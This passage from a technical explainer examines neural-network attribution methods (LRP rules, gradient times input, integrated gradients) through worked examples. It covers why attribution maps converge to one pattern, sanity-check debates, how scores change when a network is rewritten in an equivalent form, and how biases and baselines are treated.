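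| z⁺ | 7, 0 | 4.2, 2.8 | 7 |

The z⁺ scores add up correctly, but h₂ gets a score of zero even though it lowered the output by 3. Dividing the scores by the activations gives ratios of (1.4, 0) at the hidden layer and (1.4, 2.8) at the input. These ratios give the right total on this input, but they are not the backward vectors, so the equivalence no longer holds. The z⁺ rule has replaced W with its positive weights and then rescaled the result to fit the total.

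Negative contributions can also inflate the scores. Binder and colleagues prove that, with β = 1, the positive scores t layers below the output can sum to at most 2ᵗ⁻¹ × 2ᵗ times the output's relevance. The 14 in the example is exactly the bound for one layer. For ten layers the bound is 524,288, so the rule permits very large positive and negative scores that cancel to the right total. With β = 0 the scores never exceed the output's relevance, which helps explain why maps from the z⁺ rule look much cleaner.

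### Maps that hardly depend on the output

The z⁺ rule produces clean maps, but after several layers they can barely depend on where the relevance started. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced this defect to the backward step, which multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, while the second passes on 30% and 70%. Start once with all the relevance on the first unit and once with all of it on the second. After one layer the results are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers they are (0.430, 0.570) and (0.428, 0.572), because each layer shrinks the difference between them to 30% of what it was.

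This need not happen under the basic rule. If the columns were (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1.4), each would still sum to 1, but the difference would grow by a factor of 1.9 per layer.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix if the sequence itself converges to a matrix with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector, so the map at the bottom has the same pattern whatever relevances enter at the top. Only its overall scale and sign can vary, and software usually rescales a map before displaying it. A real network has a finite number of layers, and the theorem doesn't establish how close their product comes to rank 1.

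To find out, Sixt and colleagues took 200 validation images and compared attribution methods on three image classifiers: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, and a small network with six layers. They ran three tests:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image-similarity index (SSIM) that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.
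- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. The same methods again scored close to 1, even with some convolutional layers randomized.
- They replaced the relevances at a high layer with random vectors, sent these down, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point the same way. Every method they tested reached at least 0.99 except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, although α = 5 with β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16.

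Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule was within a millionth of 1. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were practically the same. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that LRP maps on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet highlighted the same foreground objects for different classes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because most images in the standard collections show one object.

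The comparison with DeepLIFT is the best evidence for their explanation. The version they tested carries positive and negative contributions in separate streams but lets each influence the other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, as the theorem predicts. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 still led to convergence, so having some negative entries is not enough to prevent it. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

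A common compromise uses the basic rule in the dense (fully connected) layers near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* reports that earlier work recommended this combination as best practice. Sixt and colleagues found that it helps only partly. On VGG-16, the dense layers could strengthen or weaken one region of the map but not change which details stood out within it. On ResNet-50, which averages over all image locations before its single dense layer, the maps still converged.

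### The defence

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of LRP's original authors, responded to the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. When they covered parts of images with patches from a blurred copy and measured how the prediction changed, several LRP variants predicted the effect much better than the gradient or gradient times input did. Yet the gradient methods did better on the test that randomizes the weights.

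Binder and colleagues argue that part of the reason is the similarity index, which includes the covariance between the two maps. This covariance is close to zero for unrelated random patterns, so a map of pure noise passes the test almost perfectly, and gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. Another part is that randomizing the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should give it a score near zero both before and after randomization. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, as they should. In ResNet-34, where skip connections carry activations past the randomized layer, even the class scores before and after randomization were clearly correlated.

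These arguments weaken the randomization test as a way to rank methods, but they are weaker objections to the other two tests. Shared lower layers explain why maps for a cat and a dog have the same blank areas, but not why the remaining areas match almost exactly, and the test with random vectors doesn't use the similarity index. In the 2025 paper on value bounds, Binder and colleagues say that the limits on αβ scores do not depend on the size of the weights, whereas those on gradients do. They consider this a form of robustness and use it to explain LRP's low sensitivity to randomized weights, but a bound on the size of the scores does not determine whether their pattern depends on the output.

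### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that the vector sent backward turns towards the input, so if the maps converge to one pattern, it may be the input. They group the z⁺ rule with methods such as guided backpropagation, which sets negative entries of the gradient to zero at each ReLU. These methods all delete terms from the backward step in a way that increases the inner product with the activations below, so they break inner-product preservation by design. In the small network, deleting the negative output weight changes (2, −1) to (2, 0), and the inner product with h rises from 7 to 10. Sending (2, 0) through W₁ᵀ gives (2, 4), whose inner product with x is also 10. Multiplying by 0.7 restores the total of 7 and gives (1.4, 2.8), the ratios of the z⁺ rule.

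In a layer of many ReLU units with random weights, a unit is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. The gradient adds the active units' weight vectors with positive and negative multipliers, so they largely cancel. Deleting the negative multipliers produces alignment because the components perpendicular to the input average out, leaving a sum that points along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer whose random weights favour no direction. They also prove that, for orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, a backward vector aligned with the hidden activations gives better alignment at the input than a random one does. Alignment can therefore build up from layer to layer. If the backward vector ends up proportional to x, the scores are proportional to the squares of the inputs, regardless of the output.

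Zheng and colleagues replaced the gradient step in VGG-16 with a modified one, layer by layer from the top. The cosine between the backward vector and the image rose as they replaced more layers, and it rose much further with random weights than with trained ones. Trained weight vectors are further from perpendicular to one another and vary more in length, so the theorems describe untrained networks better. In the trained network, the maps lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the bird in the foreground.

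Zheng and colleagues present their alignment account as a rival to convergence. They deleted most of the weights in upper layers instead of randomizing them, and the maps lost much of their content, although, as they read Sixt and colleagues, no change to the upper layers should matter. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because heavy deletion tends to create the zero columns and perpendicular columns that the theorem excludes. In another experiment, they started from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations or only the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. For high layers, both gave the same map. They cite this as evidence against the idea that large activations explain the insensitivity, but convergence would produce the same result. The two accounts may well be compatible for the z⁺ rule, with convergence explaining why the starting vector stops mattering and alignment describing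 the direction that remains. Only the alignment account covers guided backpropagation, whose steps are not products of non-negative matrices.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maps from these rules show which information in the input the network uses, not how much each input mattered. If they are right, the 4.2 and 2.8 that the z⁺ rule assigns in the small network are not shares of the 7, even though they add up to it.

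## Do the scores stay the same when the network is rewritten in an equivalent form?

For the input (3, 1), the backward vector gives scores of 6 and 1, while the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions, gives 4.2 and 2.8. Both pairs add up to 7, so we can't use the total to choose between them. A harder test is to rewrite the network without changing the function it computes and check whether the scores change.

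### Merging two linear layers

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer, because W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x. In the small network, W₂ is the row (2, −1) and W₂W₁ is the row (2, 1). The merged network has no hidden layer and computes y = 2x₁ + x₂.

Multiplying by the transpose of the merged layer gives the same vector as multiplying by the transposes of the original two layers in turn, because (W₂W₁)ᵀ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ. With most LRP rules, one step through the merged layer and two steps through the original layers can give different results.

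| Rule | Scores with two layers | Scores after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| ε = 1 | 4.375, 0.948 | 5.25, 0.875 |
| γ = 1 | 4.94, 2.06 | 6, 1 |
| z⁺ | 4.2, 2.8 | 6, 1 |

Both merged weights are positive, so the z⁺ rule drops nothing and gives the same scores as the basic rule. With two layers, the z⁺ rule drops the −3 that x₂ contributes through h₂ but keeps the 4 that x₂ contributes through h₁.

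Other ways of splitting the merged layer push the z⁺ scores much further. For any positive number c, let

h₁ = 2x₁ + (1 + c)x₂, h₂ = cx₂, y = h₁ − h₂.

The output is 2x₁ + x₂ for any c, because the two terms in c cancel. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole output of 7 to h₁, then splits it between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 6 to 1 + c, so x₂ gets 7(1 + c)/(7 + c). Setting c = 3 gives the original network, apart from a factor of 2 in h₁. With c = 53, x₂ gets 6.3 and x₁ gets 0.7.

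### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced a requirement, implementation invariance, that rules this out. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) define it as requiring that an attribution method depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, not on how the model implements it. They warn that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. Gradient times input meets the requirement because a function's derivative is the same however a program computes it.

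Sundararajan and colleagues pair implementation invariance with a second condition, that a feature must get a non-zero score if changing it alone from its baseline changes the output. They say most known methods do not meet both conditions, and they consider this a fundamental weakness. They showed that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. This criticism does not apply to LRP's basic rule on bias-free ReLU networks, where the scores equal gradient times input.

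The violation matters because training adjusts the weights according to the network's outputs, which are the same for every c. Two training runs could therefore end with the same function but different values of c, and the z⁺ rule would give different results for which input mattered. The value of c is arguably a real fact about the network, which someone studying its internal workings may want to know. But the z⁺ rule doesn't give the value of c, only a share of the output for each input, which c affects.

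The condition applies only to input scores. Two equivalent networks can have different hidden units, or none, so no method can give them the same hidden-unit scores.

### Folding in batch normalization

In practice, merging most often involves batch normalization. After training, this layer takes each unit's sum z, subtracts a fixed mean μ, divides by a fixed standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale s and adds a learned shift b. These steps are affine, so a developer can fold them into a neighbouring linear layer by multiplying the unit's weights by s/σ and adjusting its bias. LRP users call this folding canonization when they do it before computing the scores.

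Suppose h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 3, so that z = 2h₁ − h₂ = 7, and z is then normalized with μ = −3, σ = 2, s = 1 and b = 0. The normalized value is (7 + 3)/2 = 5, of which 3.5 comes from z and 1.5 from the constant. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a form of the z⁺ rule in which a positive bias receives a share of the relevance. If the unit's relevance is 5, this rule assigns 3.5 to z, and all of that passes to h₁ because only h₁ contributes positively to z. Folding the normalization into the linear layer gives weights of 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 1.5. The positive contributions are then 5 from h₁ and 1.5 from the bias, so the score of h₁ becomes 5 × 5/6.5, or about 3.85. Gradient times input gives h₁ and h₂ scores of 5 and −1.5 both before and after folding.

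Canonization makes LRP scores independent of whether a developer wrote the normalization as a separate layer, but it does not make them implementation invariant. If x₁ and x₂ are pixel intensities, which are never negative, adding a ReLU after each hidden unit in the family above does not change the output. The networks then have no adjacent linear layers to merge, but the z⁺ scores still depend on c.

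### Expanding the network into paths

Merging removes the hidden layer. One can also go the other way and write the output as a sum over every path from an input to the output. In a linear network, a path contributes the input's value times all the weights along the path. In a ReLU network, each unit on the path also contributes a factor of 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. The small network has four paths:

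| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Score of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| From x₂ | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Score of the hidden unit | 10 | −3 | 7 |

Each row adds up to an input score, and each column adds up to a hidden score. Conservation holds between the two layers because both sets of scores sum the same four numbers.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses the same kind of table for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. Summing a neuron's entries over all inputs gives its "conductance", a term from earlier work. Summing over only the inputs in one region of an image shows which neurons account for the credit given to that region.

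They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, using the image classifier ResNet-152. When they removed the 1% of neurons in one convolutional layer that scored highest for the region around the right-hand light, the classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996 and the credit moved to the left-hand light. When they removed the top 1% by conductance for the whole image, confidence fell to 0.939 and the credit scattered. This is only one image, but the result suggests that the entries of the table hold information that the row and column sums do not.

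Finding every entry takes a lot of computation, because here every neuron counts as a separate output. Lundstrom and colleagues speed this up by moving only the chosen inputs a small step, measuring how much each neuron changes, and multiplying that change by the gradient at that neuron. In the small network, running x₂ = 1 forward by itself gives (2, 3), and multiplying this entry by entry with the backward vector (2, −1) gives the row (4, −3).

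### Cancellation between paths

The 4 and the −3 in the score of x₂ partly cancel, and *Playing the Network Backward* describes a way to keep them separate without listing the paths. It splits each weight matrix by sign and treats the backward pass as a game between two players, in which a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. This gives two vectors with no negative entries, one for the weights of positive paths and one for the weights of negative paths. In the small network they are (2, 0) and (0, 1) at the hidden layer, and (2, 4) and (0, 3) at the input. The paper proves that in a ReLU network the first vector minus the second is the gradient, which is (2, 1) at the input here.

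In the family with the free number c, the two vectors are (2, 1 + c) and (0, c). Their difference does not depend on c, but the amount of cancellation does, and it can be arbitrarily large. Cancellation is therefore a property of the implementation, which can be useful. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that when the weights of trained networks were replaced with random ones, a distance between path distributions separated the two computations even where the attribution maps stayed similar. The same distance would also separate two networks that differ only in c, although they compute the same function.

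*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) presents an attribution method in which the user sets a constant for each layer. The constant controls how much the cancelled effects of conflicting features show up in the scores.

### Changing coordinates

Suppose x₁ is a person's wage income and x₂ their interest income, and someone replaces these inputs with total income and interest income, x′ = (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The input (3, 1) becomes (4, 1). Substituting x₁ = x₁′ − x₂′ turns the output 2x₁ + x₂ into 2x₁′ − x₂′, so the backward vector is (2, −1) and the scores are 8 and −1, which still sum to 7.

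The second feature is interest, with a value of 1, in both versions, but its score changes from 1 to −1. Both scores are correct, because a partial derivative depends on which other quantities stay fixed. An extra unit of interest raises the output by 1 if wages stay fixed. If total income stays fixed instead, the extra unit replaces a unit of wages, which contributed 2, so the output falls by 1.

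For a general change of coordinates, let D be an invertible matrix. Activations become a′ = Da, and the backward vector becomes t′ = (D⁻¹)ᵀt. The transpose identity then gives

t′·a′ = ((D⁻¹)ᵀt)·(Da) = t·(D⁻¹Da) = t·a.

The two D's cancel in the total, but not in the separate products.

At a hidden layer, such a change can leave the input and output unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives the general method of replacing the activations h with Dh and the next weight matrix W with WD⁻¹. In the small network, adding h₂ to h₁ changes the activations from (5, 3) to (8, 3), and the output weights become (2, −3). The hidden scores change from 10 and −3 to 16 and −9, while the input scores stay at 6 and 1.

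Conservation fixes the sum of the hidden scores, but the individual scores depend on the choice of coordinates. With a suitable D, they can be any two numbers s₁ and s₂ that add up to 7. One such D sends h to (1, 1) and sends vectors perpendicular to t to vectors perpendicular to (s₁, s₂). An invertible D can do this because h is not perpendicular to t. The new backward vector is then (s₁, s₂), and since both activations are 1, these are also the scores.

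### Which changes matter

Changing the units of a single activation does not change its score. If h₁ becomes ten times larger, its entry in the backward vector becomes ten times smaller, and its score stays at 10. Scores taken from the backward vector alone would change. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves a similar result for gradients with respect to weights. If each component of a model contains two factors that can be rescaled in opposite directions, some choice of scales will produce any desired ranking of the components by gradient size without changing the function.

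Shifting an input's zero point can change the scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius to motivate affine scale invariance, the requirement that such conversions leave the scores unchanged. If the output is twice the Fahrenheit temperature, gradient times input gives 50 °F a score of 100. In Celsius, the temperature is 10 and the gradient is 3.6, so the score is 36 and the remaining 64 becomes a bias term. Multiplying the gradient by the temperature's difference from a baseline of 32 °F (0 °C) gives a score of 36 in both units.

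The problem comes from mixing activations, which is not possible in some layers. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so in general ReLU(h₁ + h₂) differs from ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂). Reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers are the only changes that have the same effect whether applied before or after the ReLU. The units of such a layer therefore form a preferred basis, a set of coordinates that the computation singles out.

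The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that each block reads from and adds to, has no preferred basis in many models. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) mentions two methods for storing language models in fewer bits, QuaRot and SpinQuant, which rotate the residual stream and absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights. The rotated model computes the same function at full precision, but the score for entry 512 of the stream, for example, now applies to a different direction.

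Scores for whole vectors avoid this problem. Jantsch and colleagues score each token by the inner product of its entire embedding and the backward vector, and a rotation doesn't change that number. The same is true of the score for the vector that an attention head adds to the stream.

Rescaling each layer by a different amount also leaves these inner products unchanged, though it can mislead anyone who compares the sizes of gradients. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) multiplies the residual stream by a different positive number at each depth and compensates elsewhere, so the function stays the same but a diagnostic based on the Jacobian changes. The compensation requires a scaling factor on the skip connections, which a standard transformer doesn't have, so the rewritten network has a slightly different architecture.

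### A coordinate axiom for integrated gradients

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. This was difficult partly because hidden layers can lack a preferred basis. In the short post *Interpretability*, Apollo's researchers argue that integrated gradients stands out from other methods because it behaves well under coordinate changes.

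The argument starts from four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity, and sensitivity, which requires a score of zero for any activation that the function does not depend on. Apollo cites a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman that only path methods satisfy all four. A path method moves from the baseline to the actual activations along some path and credits each activation with the change in output that its movement causes. The path must be monotone, meaning that no activation moves back towards its baseline. Averages over several such paths also count as path methods.

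Apollo then adds a fifth axiom, which is that when we rotate the coordinates so that the activation vector lies along the first axis, the first component should receive the whole attribution, because the others are zero. For x = (3, 1), the rotated input is (√10, 0), and the small network's scores are 7 and 0, which satisfies the axiom.

Apollo argues that only the straight path survives, and calls the argument a proof sketch. The argument uses a function that grows in proportion to the distance along the activation vector, multiplied by a bell-shaped factor that equals 1 on the straight line and falls off to either side. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) and the path goes through (1, 0). If the bell factor is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from the line, the direction of the activation vector gets about 75% of the credit. The perpendicular direction gets the other 25%, although the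 activations have no component in that direction at either end of the path.

The calculation is correct, and averaging over paths does not help, because every monotone path that leaves the line gives the perpendicular directions a positive total. But the calculation uses a path chosen in the original coordinates, whereas the axiom, as worded, applies the method in the rotated coordinates. For example, one method raises the first activation to its full value and then the second. In the original coordinates, its path to (1, 1) goes through (1, 0). In the rotated coordinates, the target is (√2, 0), so the method raises only the first component, which receives the entire attribution. This method satisfies all five axioms as worded, but it is not integrated gradients.

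If the path must rotate along with the coordinates, it must be a straight line. The coordinates can be rotated so that every component except the first starts and ends at zero. A monotone path cannot change those components, so it is straight in the rotated coordinates. Rotation keeps straight lines straight, so the original path is straight too.

### The uniqueness claims

Lundstrom and colleagues found a separate problem with the appeal to Friedman's theorem in the original paper on integrated gradients. Friedman studied how to share costs among customers, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. Neural networks meet neither condition. Without these conditions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 0.5), the path can run from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then down to (1, 0.5).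 This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −0.5. The scores add up to the output of 0.5, but the score for x₂ is negative even though raising x₂ never lowers f between the baseline and the input.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output. Apollo's argument also depends on this axiom. The drawback is that the axiom excludes paths that double back, and conductance corresponds to a path through the hidden layer that may do so. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that such paths are useful.

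Sundararajan and colleagues tried to single out the straight path by symmetry, requiring equal scores for interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other paths also meet this requirement if they leave the straight line only when the values differ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out these paths by adding affine scale invariance. This lets them rescale all inputs that differ from their baselines, without changing the scores, so that every baseline is 0 and every value is 1. Symmetry then applies to all of these inputs at once.

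That result covers methods that use a single monotone path, which excludes the Shapley value, an alternative that averages over every order of switching the inputs from baseline to actual value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients on x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs at 2 and baselines of zero. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output, while integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it. They find the integrated gradients division fairer, but think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best.

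### Completeness decides

An older result from economics shows how much the coordinate axioms achieve by themselves. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, asked what a producer should charge for each of several goods made together. A good's price times its quantity corresponds to an attribution score. They required that:

- prices do not depend on the units of measurement
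- goods that play the same role in the cost, such as red and blue cars, have the same price
- prices add up when costs do
- no price is negative if making more never lowers the cost

They proved that every price must then be a weighted average of the good's marginal cost (the partial derivative of the cost function with respect to that good's quantity) along the straight line from zero to the quantities produced. The weights are the same for every good and every cost function. If revenue must also equal cost (completeness), the weights are uniform and the result is integrated gradients. *Allocation of Shared Costs*, by Billera and Heath, had independently reached the same uniqueness result.

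But if the last requirement must hold even when the cost is non-decreasing only near the current quantities, all the weight falls on the end of the line. The price is then the marginal cost there, up to a constant factor, and the score is gradient times input. Samet and Tauman's theorems assume smooth functions and a baseline of zero, so they do not cover ReLU networks directly. Under those assumptions, gradient times input and integrated gradients handle changes of units and the merging of equivalent goods equally well, and they differ only in completeness.

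Criticism in the comments on Apollo's post also focused mainly on completeness. One commenter thought it unnecessary, doubted that any sensible method could provide it, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. An author replied that scores hardly count as attributions without some normalization of this kind, but did not claim to be very confident.

Integrated gradients does not give coordinate-independent scores, even if one accepts all the axioms. On a linear function it equals gradient times input, so it also gives 6 and 1 in one set of coordinates and 8 and −1 in the other. The straight path is the same in all linear coordinates, but how the total is divided among components depends on the basis, which someone still has to choose.

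A single input isn't enough to make that choice. As Apollo Research explained in the comments, the relevant direction would always be the one in which the activation vector points, so every activation vector would become its own feature. Apollo developed this argument for *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which therefore derives its basis from many inputs. Its researchers describe their construction as a guess at the best one. They combine the scores from different inputs by taking the root mean square, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

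## What happens to the total at biases and nonlinear functions?

Gradient times input is complete only if no step between input and output adds to the total or takes from it. Linear layers without biases meet this condition. If a layer has a bias vector b, it outputs Wx + b, and the transpose identity becomes

t·(Wx + b) = (Wᵀt)·x + t·b.

The vector to send down is still Wᵀt, because adding a constant doesn't change how the output depends on x. But the inner product of Wᵀt with x now differs from the total by t·b, which is the bias's contribution.

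Suppose h₁ in the small network has a bias of 2. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations are (7, 3) and the output is 2×7 − 3 = 11. The backward vectors are still (2, −1) and (2, 1), so the input scores are 6 and 1, which sum to 7. The bias accounts for the other 2×2 = 4. In a deep network, every layer with biases has a term like this, and the input scores leave out all of them.

### Giving the biases their own scores

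A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In the example, W₁ then has the rows (1, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 0), the input is (3, 1, 1), and multiplying (2, −1) by the transpose gives (2, 1, 4). The scores are 6, 1 and 4, which sum to 11. For a bias in a higher layer, the layers below have to pass the 1 along unchanged. Biases that share a single 1 get only a combined score, so each bias needs its own 1 to get a separate score.

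Srinivas and Fleuret use this device to prove that every ReLU network satisfies

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b,

where b lists all the biases in the network and the subscripts show what the gradient is taken with respect to. The list has to include constants that developers don't usually call biases, such as those from the running averages in batch normalization. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

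In a purely linear network, the biases contribute the same amount for every input, so someone comparing two inputs can ignore them. In a ReLU network, their contribution depends on which units are active. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 0, the ReLU is active, the bias scores are 1 and −1, and the output is 0. At x = 2, the ReLU is inactive, the bias scores are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. Only x changed, but its score is zero at both points, so the bias scores account for the whole change in the output.

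The bias part can carry a lot of information about the input. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that the bias part alone gave a model more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, compared with about 1% for guessing.

The drawback is that a user who wanted only pixel scores also gets scores for thousands of neurons. In a convolutional network, each filter applies the same bias at every position in the image, so its bias scores form a small map. Srinivas and Fleuret's method FullGrad takes the absolute values of these maps, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to the map for the inputs. These steps discard the signs and sizes that made the full set of scores add up, so the combined map is no longer complete. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the practical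 implementation also leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers.

### Spreading the bias over the inputs

LRP can instead give the bias's share to the inputs by leaving the bias out when it computes the fractions. In the example, h₁ has a relevance of 14, and x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 and 2 to its activation, so they get 8.4 and 5.6. With the −3 that x₂ gets through h₂, the input scores are 8.4 and 2.6, which sum to 11. This rule multiplies the backward vector's entry for h₁ by 7/5, the ratio of h₁'s activation to the part that came from the inputs.

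This ratio grows as the inputs contribute less. For x = (0.03, 0.01), the output is 4.07. Setting both inputs to zero would lower it by only 0.07, yet the spreading rule gives them scores of 2.46 and 1.61. If the contributions to h₁ cancelled exactly, the rule would divide by zero.

If the denominator includes the bias, as in the equivalence proof by Shrikumar and colleagues, the bias keeps 2/7 of the 14, the correct value of 4, and the inputs get 6 and 1. Two programs described as implementing LRP's basic rule can therefore give different scores if they define the denominator differently.

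### Networks without biases

A developer can also avoid the problem by training a network without biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. They also measured how far gradient times input was from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input.

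| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Without biases, the two methods agree because multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which ReLUs are active. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to x, so its average equals the gradient at x. The small differences in the last column come from approximating the average with a finite number of points.

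Training without biases lowers accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points. This is compatible with the CIFAR-100 result because that network had learned to use its biases, while a network trained without them can learn to compensate in other ways.

Hesse and colleagues wanted scores that can be computed quickly enough to use at every training step, so that a developer can penalize a network for relying on the wrong features. For ResNet-50, they estimate that training with their method is about 130 times faster than with a sampling version of integrated gradients that uses 32 reference inputs. Removing the biases also keeps a classifier's predictions the same when contrast is reduced, because all the class scores are multiplied by the same factor and stay in the same order. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while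 that of the version without biases stayed constant.

The restriction has disadvantages too. A network without biases always outputs zero when its input is zero, which some tasks don't allow. Hesse and colleagues recommend first checking whether a given network can do without biases. The restriction also doesn't help with a network already trained with biases, because removing them would change the function to be explained.

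### Measuring from a baseline

If we subtract the layer's output for a baseline input x′ from its output for x, the bias cancels:

(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′).

The transpose identity then holds for the differences, t·(h − h′) = (Wᵀt)·(x − x′), where h and h′ are the layer's outputs for the input x and the baseline x′. The backward vector is unchanged, but each score is now an entry of that vector times the corresponding activation's difference from its baseline value.

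At a baseline of (0, 0), the small network outputs 4, and the scores of 6 and 1 account for the increase from 4 to 11. At a baseline of (1, 1), it outputs 7. x₁ then gets 2×2 = 4, and x₂ gets 0 because it has the same value in both inputs.

| Treatment of the bias | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of the bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Spread over the inputs | 8.4 | 2.6 | none | 11 |
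| Baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 1 | none | 7 = 11 − 4 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | none | 4 = 11 − 7 |

The axioms, including the one about coordinate changes, do not determine the baseline, so someone has to choose it. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices as all zeros, the average input, random samples from the training data, and a neutral version of the input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, because the attribution scores then describe the input alone. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, like a black image, because a near-zero output isn't enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can make the network's output for "elephant" zero, and using this photograph as the baseline would put traces of the microscope into the attribution scores. For text they use a vector of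 zeros, which corresponds to no actual word.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the choice of baseline depends on what the user wants to compare the input with. The paper uses a black background for handwritten digits, and either the expected frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA. A baseline of zeros can mislead when zero is meaningful, because it tends to give low scores to features with values near zero.

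### Baselines have to agree between layers

Hidden layers also need baselines, and W(x − x′) equals h − h′ only if the hidden baseline h′ is what the layer computes from x′. If the hidden layer uses another baseline h*, its scores sum to t·(h − h*), while the input scores still sum to t·(h − h′). The totals then differ by t·(h′ − h*).

Gradient times input makes this mistake whenever the network has biases, because it implicitly uses zero as the baseline at every layer. In the example, the input (0, 0) gives hidden activations of (2, 0), not (0, 0). The hidden scores sum to 11 and the input scores sum to 7, and the bias accounts for the difference of 4. A sigmoid causes the same inconsistency without any bias, since it maps 0 to 0.5.

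Using each layer's average activation over a dataset as its baseline works for linear layers, where the average output is the output for the average input, but it fails at nonlinear functions. Suppose a ReLU receives −1 for one input and 1 for another. The average before it is 0. It outputs 0 and 1, so the average after it is 0.5, although ReLU(0) = 0. When the ReLU receives 1, attributions in the layer above account for a difference of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while those in the layer below account for the change from ReLU(0) to ReLU(1), which is 1.

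Shrikumar and colleagues keep baselines consistent by running one reference input through the network and using each unit's activation as its baseline. To compare with a whole dataset, one can repeat the calculation for several reference inputs and average the scores instead of the activations. In the ReLU example, the reference −1 gives a score of 1 and the reference 1 gives a score of 0. Their average is 0.5, which equals the difference between the output of 1 and the average output for the two references.

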